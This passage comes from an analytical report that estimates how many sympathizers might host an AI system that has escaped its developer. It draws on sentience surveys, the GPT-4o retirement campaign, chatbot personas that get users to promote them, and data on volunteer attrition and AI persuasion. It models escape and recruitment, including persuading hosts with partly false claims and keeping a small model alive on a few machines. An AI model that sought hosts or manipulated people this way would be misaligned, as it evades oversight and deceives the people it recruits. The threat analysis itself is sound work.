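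Suppose an AI system has 1.2 million sympathizers and reaches all of them. If 5% would run its software and 10% of those would accept the legal risk, it starts with 1,200,000 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 6,000 hosts. These inputs are assumptions to illustrate the arithmetic. If the work needs a graphics card that only a tenth of these people own, the system starts with 600.

The number of sympathizers is the hardest input to estimate. No survey seems to have asked people whether they would host an AI system, so the evidence has to come from people who hold related beliefs or have already done something for an AI model.

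### Beliefs about sentience and rights

The Sentience Institute, a US research group, has surveyed American adults about AI since 2021. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2023 one in five believed some AI system was already sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. The institute repeated the survey in late 2024. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 17% of a nationally representative sample of 1,099 adults thought sentient AIs existed, 45% thought they did not, and 38% were unsure.

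The United States has about 265 million adults, so 17% is about 45 million people. But believing that an AI system has feelings is very different from wanting to help it escape its developer. In the same survey, 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI. The 38% who supported legal rights in 2023 were asked what the law should do, and agreeing didn't require them to do anything.

Fear of AI could also reduce sympathy for it. In the *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023), people felt significantly more threatened by AI in 2023 than in 2021. Support for policies protecting sentient AIs seemed to fall, though that change could have been due to chance. The researchers suggest that more attention to the dangers of AI may reduce concern for AI systems themselves. A system running outside its developer's control would draw a lot of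 attention to those dangers.

The 2024 survey also included 1,510 people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. They knew more about AI than the representative sample, and more of them had talked with an AI or robot (64% compared with 29%). Only 11% believed that sentient AIs existed. This doesn't necessarily mean that the technical people most able to host an AI system are less likely to sympathize with it. Pauketat and colleagues found that exposure to AI went with more moral concern for it, so something else about the Prolific sample must explain the difference.

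### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI's GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT from May 2024 until August 2025, when the company replaced it with GPT-5. Users protested, and OpenAI quickly restored it for paying customers. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

About 800 million people used ChatGPT each week in late 2025. If OpenAI's percentage refers to these weekly users, about 800,000 people were still choosing GPT-4o. If it refers to daily users, the number was lower. Some users disputed the figure. The February 2026 petition *Save GPT-4o* complained that free users could not select the model and that ChatGPT often switched paying users to a newer one. The figure could therefore understate how many people liked GPT-4o.

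Far fewer people joined the campaign. The main petition had 21,900 signatures a few days after the retirement, according to Government Technology's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026). That is 2.7% of 800,000, and some signers probably no longer used the model every day. By 22 May, Change.org's topic page *4o* listed 23,689 supporters, only 8% more.

An even smaller group did most of the posting. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from only 381 accounts over nine days in August 2025. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, found 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts over eight months and in 38 languages. Posting peaked around the retirement in February and then gradually declined.

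The posts had received 58 million views by the time Wu collected them, which suggests that a few thousand committed people can get a cause widely noticed without winning many more active supporters. The total does not show how many people the campaign reached, because one person can account for many views.

Some campaigners wanted to run GPT-4o themselves. The petition *Open Source GPT-4o* asked OpenAI to release the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that communities could "run it locally". It had 1,966 signatures on 12 May 2026. *Save GPT-4o*, which also asked for the weights, for research and preservation, had 463 on 22 May. Signing the first petition comes closest, among the campaign's measurable actions, to volunteering as a host.

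Few of the signers could have run GPT-4o at home. OpenAI has not published its size, but the petition's organizer, Jacqui Damore, estimated 200 to 500 billion parameters. By the rule used earlier for Petals, even a model of the lower size would fill the memory of 17 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each. The campaigners planned guides to running smaller substitutes at home. An update to the petition, *999*, said before the retirement that the guides would soon be ready, but the petition's text still listed them as "coming soon" in May. The page may have been out of date, or the work may have stalled.

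### Why fondness for a product is weak evidence

GPT-4o's users wanted to keep a model that helped them. Lai found signs of emotional attachment in about 27% of posts, and about 13% described depending on the model for work or other practical tasks. A host, by contrast, gives computing power to a system and may get nothing back. At AI Horde, only about one person hosted for every 200 who had used the free service.

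Most of the campaigners' complaints were also about OpenAI's treatment of its customers. Their *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused the company of breaking its promises and giving too little notice. Someone who makes these complaints wants OpenAI to keep providing a lawful service, and might be horrified by a model that had escaped from the company.

Practical ways to keep using the model attracted little discussion. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it left the model available through its API, the paid service for programmers. It later removed the most recent version but kept an older one. By Wu's count, only 2.3% of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives, including the API. People may have discussed these elsewhere, but most of the public campaign consisted of asking OpenAI to reverse its decision.

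The attachment could still matter. Among the posts in Wu's study that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, more than any other reason. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built to respond to people's emotions can lead its users to oppose its retirement. Some of those users might do more than protest if they believed the model was in danger. But GPT-4o never asked them for a computer, so the campaign does not show how they would have responded.

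### People who act for chatbot personas

A smaller group has already done unpaid work for what they believed to be an AI's interests. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes personas that chatbots adopt in conversation and that persuade users to promote certain interests, such as "awakening" more personas. Lopez found that most of these users did not have psychosis. According to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, about 30% of the personas later organized a project with the user. Users posted texts that the chatbot had largely written, and some copied messages between accounts so that two chatbots could talk to each other.

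Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising* says the chatbots probably have no interests of their own and are probably copying cultish language from their training data. This makes little difference to an estimate of how many people might host an AI system, because people can act for one if they merely believe that it wants something. In a reply to comments on *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez suggested that these users wanted to help but also enjoyed the inflated sense of importance the chatbot gave them. An AI system could make its hosts feel important in the same way.

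These cases are better evidence of willingness to help than the petitions are, because the users spent time helping the AI. But copying text is free and usually legal, and none of the documented cases seems to involve a user setting up a server for a persona. Lopez found people who had posted publicly about their personas, so the 30% does not apply to chatbot users in general. Nobody knows how many such users there are, and the estimate below does not count them separately.

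### Low, middle and high cases

In the low case, the only sympathizers are the people who signed the main petition. The middle case counts everyone who was still choosing GPT-4o each day. The high case assumes that one in ten of the Americans who believe sentient AIs exist would sympathize with the system.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Sourced or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathizers | 24,000 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | Low: signatures, sourced. Middle: calculated from OpenAI's 0.1%. High: 17% sourced, one in ten assumed. Treating any of these groups as sympathizers is an assumption |
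| Share who hear the request | 25% | 50% | 100% | Assumed |
| Conversion rate | 1% | 2.5% | 5% | Estimated from lawful science projects; assumed to apply here |
| Suitable hardware | 5% | 10% | 30% | Estimated by comparing projects |
| Acceptance of legal risk | 5% | 10% | 30% | Assumed |
| Starting hosts | 0.15 | 100 | 20,250 | Calculated |

In the low case, the system would probably find no hosts. In the middle case, 10,000 people would be willing to install the software, 1,000 of them would have suitable hardware, and 100 of those would accept the legal risk. If ordinary computers were good enough, the middle case would give 1,000 hosts.

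Actual numbers could exceed the high case, because it leaves out everyone outside the United States and because the system might be a newer model with many more admirers than GPT-4o still had by 2026. A middle case based on GPT-4o could be much too high, because people attached to one model may not care about another.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of sympathizers. The high figure is nearly 190 times the low one, while no other input varies by more than a factor of six. Better surveys would therefore improve the estimate more than further study of volunteer computing would. A useful survey would ask about a specific system and a specific request, and would mention the electricity bill and the legal risk.

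The full range, from 0.15 hosts to 20,250, is wider than it needs to be, because all five inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme. If they vary independently, the ratio *R* between the ends of the combined range is given approximately by

(ln *R*)² = (ln 187.5)² + (ln 4)² + (ln 5)² + (ln 6)² + (ln 6)²

Each number on the right is an input's high value divided by its low value. This gives an *R* of about 490, compared with 135,000 when all the inputs move together. The range runs from two or three hosts to about 1,200, centred on 55, the geometric mean of the two extreme results. However, an AI system with more sympathizers would probably also reach a larger share of them, and they would probably be less worried about the law. That would make the extremes more likely than this calculation implies.

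Converting 20% of sympathizers instead of 2.5% would raise the middle case from 100 hosts to 800, but a rate that high doesn't fit the GPT-4o campaign. At 2.5%, the middle case already assumes that 10,000 people would install the software if hardware and legal risk were no obstacle. That is almost half the number who had signed the main petition by mid-February, and signing takes a minute and brings no risk. A much higher rate is more plausible for a small, committed group.

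The 1,966 people who wanted to run GPT-4o locally are such a group. If all of those who had the hardware and accepted the risk hosted an AI system, there would be about 20 hosts using the middle values for those two inputs, and about 180 using the high values. The middle case falls within that range. This check is rough because it reuses those two inputs, but it replaces the three most speculative ones with a count of people who took some action.

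### How many hosts would remain

In the earlier example of 6,000 hosts, the number remaining over time depends heavily on the pattern of departures. If hosts leave at a constant rate and stay for 90 days on average, the number remaining after *t* days is 6,000 × exp(−*t*/90), or about 100 after a year. The table compares this assumption with three others.

| Time | Constant rate, 90-day mean | Same, but 600 hosts stay three years on average | SETI@home's survival curve | Constant rate, plus 100 new hosts a day |
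|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 30 days | 4,300 | 4,450 | 3,950 | 6,850 |
| 6 months | 790 | 1,220 | 1,820 | 8,600 |
| 1 year | 100 | 520 | 1,010 | 8,950 |
| 2 years | 2 | 310 | 420 | 9,000 |

If a tenth of the hosts are committed, they make little difference in the first month but make up more than 80% of the hosts left after a year. They also raise the average stay to about 190 days, almost exactly the mean that researchers measured at SETI@home. So an AI system could lose most of its hosts within months and still have several hundred two years later.

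New arrivals matter even more. With 100 new hosts a day and a 90-day mean stay, the number settles at 9,000 whatever it was at the start:

*N*(*t*) = 9,000 + (*N*(0) − 9,000) × exp(−*t*/90)

However, 100 new hosts a day is 36,500 a year. In the example, only one sympathizer in 200 becomes a host, so the system would have to reach 7.3 million new sympathizers every year. Its original 1.2 million would supply only 60 days of recruits. SETI@home gained hosts much faster than 100 a day for years, but it was lawful and famous. KataGo gained about 14 contributors a month.

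If hosts quit at the rate SETI@home's volunteers did, the 100 hosts in the middle case would fall to 30 after six months and 17 after a year. If each machine is available about 60% of the time, about ten of those 17 would be available at any given time. The high case would have about 3,400 hosts left after a year. Both one-year figures could be too high, because running a graphics card costs money and an arrest might lead hosts to quit.

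### Which parts of the precedent carry over

Attrition is probably the best-supported part of the comparison, because volunteers' early enthusiasm faded in projects on subjects as different as the search for alien signals, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. A few large donors also did a large share of the work in nearly every project with records.

The share of people who agree when asked is less certain to carry over from volunteer computing, because it depends on who is asked and who asks. An AI system could have a long private conversation with each potential volunteer, which a science project could not do.

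*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, on how well AI models persuade people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person, and then rated their agreement again. The AI models changed people's views more than every group of human persuaders did, including elite competitive debaters, whom they beat by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale. The debaters had researched the topics in advance and could win cash prizes.

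The advantage seems to come from the amount of information. An AI model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its speed and message length to human levels, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so an AI system might recruit hosts with arguments that were partly false.

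The fourth experiment is closer to hosting because it involved giving something up. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. On average, those who talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more than those who had an unrelated conversation, and those who talked to an AI model gave 21.3 pence more. If an AI system could similarly triple the conversion rate, the middle case would rise from 100 hosts to 300.

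That would still be a small number, and the gain would probably be smaller. In the study, the share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher with the AI model than with the fundraisers. Donors also gave more each, but that could mean adding only a few pence, and an AI system needs people who will agree to host at all. The participants were also giving away only part of a £1 bonus, to a respected charity, whereas a host with a powerful graphics card could pay $315 a year for electricity, by the earlier estimate, and might break the law.

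The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026. In the policy experiments, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points after five to ten months, though it was still larger than the human persuaders'. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI model nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

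It matters less that persuasion fades if the client runs unattended, because a host who is persuaded for only one evening may leave it installed for a year. The AI system could also keep talking to its hosts, and the researchers think the real-world effects may depend on how often people talk to AI. But it would first have to get people's attention, and the researchers doubt that many people outside a paid study would talk for as long as the policy conversations lasted, a median of 14 minutes. They also note that online platforms control who can contact their users.

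An AI system could also offer hosts something in return, such as free help with their own work. This could raise both the conversion rate and the length of stay, particularly if the system were better than anything people could use legally. Otherwise, a subscription or a freely available model would give them similar help without the legal risk. People have accepted considerable risk from OpenClaw because it does useful things for them, but AI Horde attracted few hosts by giving priority to their own requests. People who hosted mainly for such benefits would be closer to paid hosts than to sympathizers.

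A crisis could increase both the number of sympathizers and the share of them who heard the request at the same time. When the pandemic began, Folding@home gained over 400,000 devices in two weeks. If a company announced it was about to delete a model that many people believed was suffering, some of them might react just as quickly. The GPT-4o retirement, a mild version of such a crisis, brought a burst of posts and signatures, but the petition then grew very little. Even after a larger surge, hosts would leave at least as fast as the survival curve predicts.

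### Publicity and the size of the network

Recruiting thousands of hosts requires publicity, and the authorities would see it too. They could warn the public, ask online platforms to remove the request and sign up as hosts. Internet providers and security companies could look for the software. The share of sympathizers who hear the request and the share who accept the legal risk are therefore linked. If publicity doubled the share who heard the request but led to official warnings that cut the share who accepted the risk from 30% to 10%, the system would have a third fewer hosts.

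This effect would be weaker for a system already in the news, because the authorities would know about it anyway and an appeal for computers would add less to the risk. A surge of hosts could also come before the first arrests, as the attacks on PayPal did in 2010. But the high case depends on people seeing legal risk as remote. If reports of home searches lowered acceptance from 30% to between 5% and 10%, and existing hosts reacted as new ones would, the 20,250 hosts would fall to between 3,400 and 6,750, even before ordinary attrition.

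A system that needed only a few hosts could avoid most of this publicity. If its model fits on a single graphics card, one host can keep a copy running. If hosts leave independently and follow SETI@home's retention curve, the chance that at least one remains after a year is 43% starting with three hosts and 84% starting with ten. With the middle case's 100 hosts, at least one would almost certainly remain. A low estimate of the number of hosts therefore does not rule out one who keeps a small model running for years.

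The number of hosts would limit how much the system could do. By the earlier calculation for Petals, keeping one model of 175 billion parameters available most of the time would take about 90 graphics cards. The middle case starts with 100 hosts, and if each had one card, the total would fall below 90 within about three days. To run large models continuously, the system would need far more sympathizers than the middle case assumes, or computers from people who were not sympathizers.
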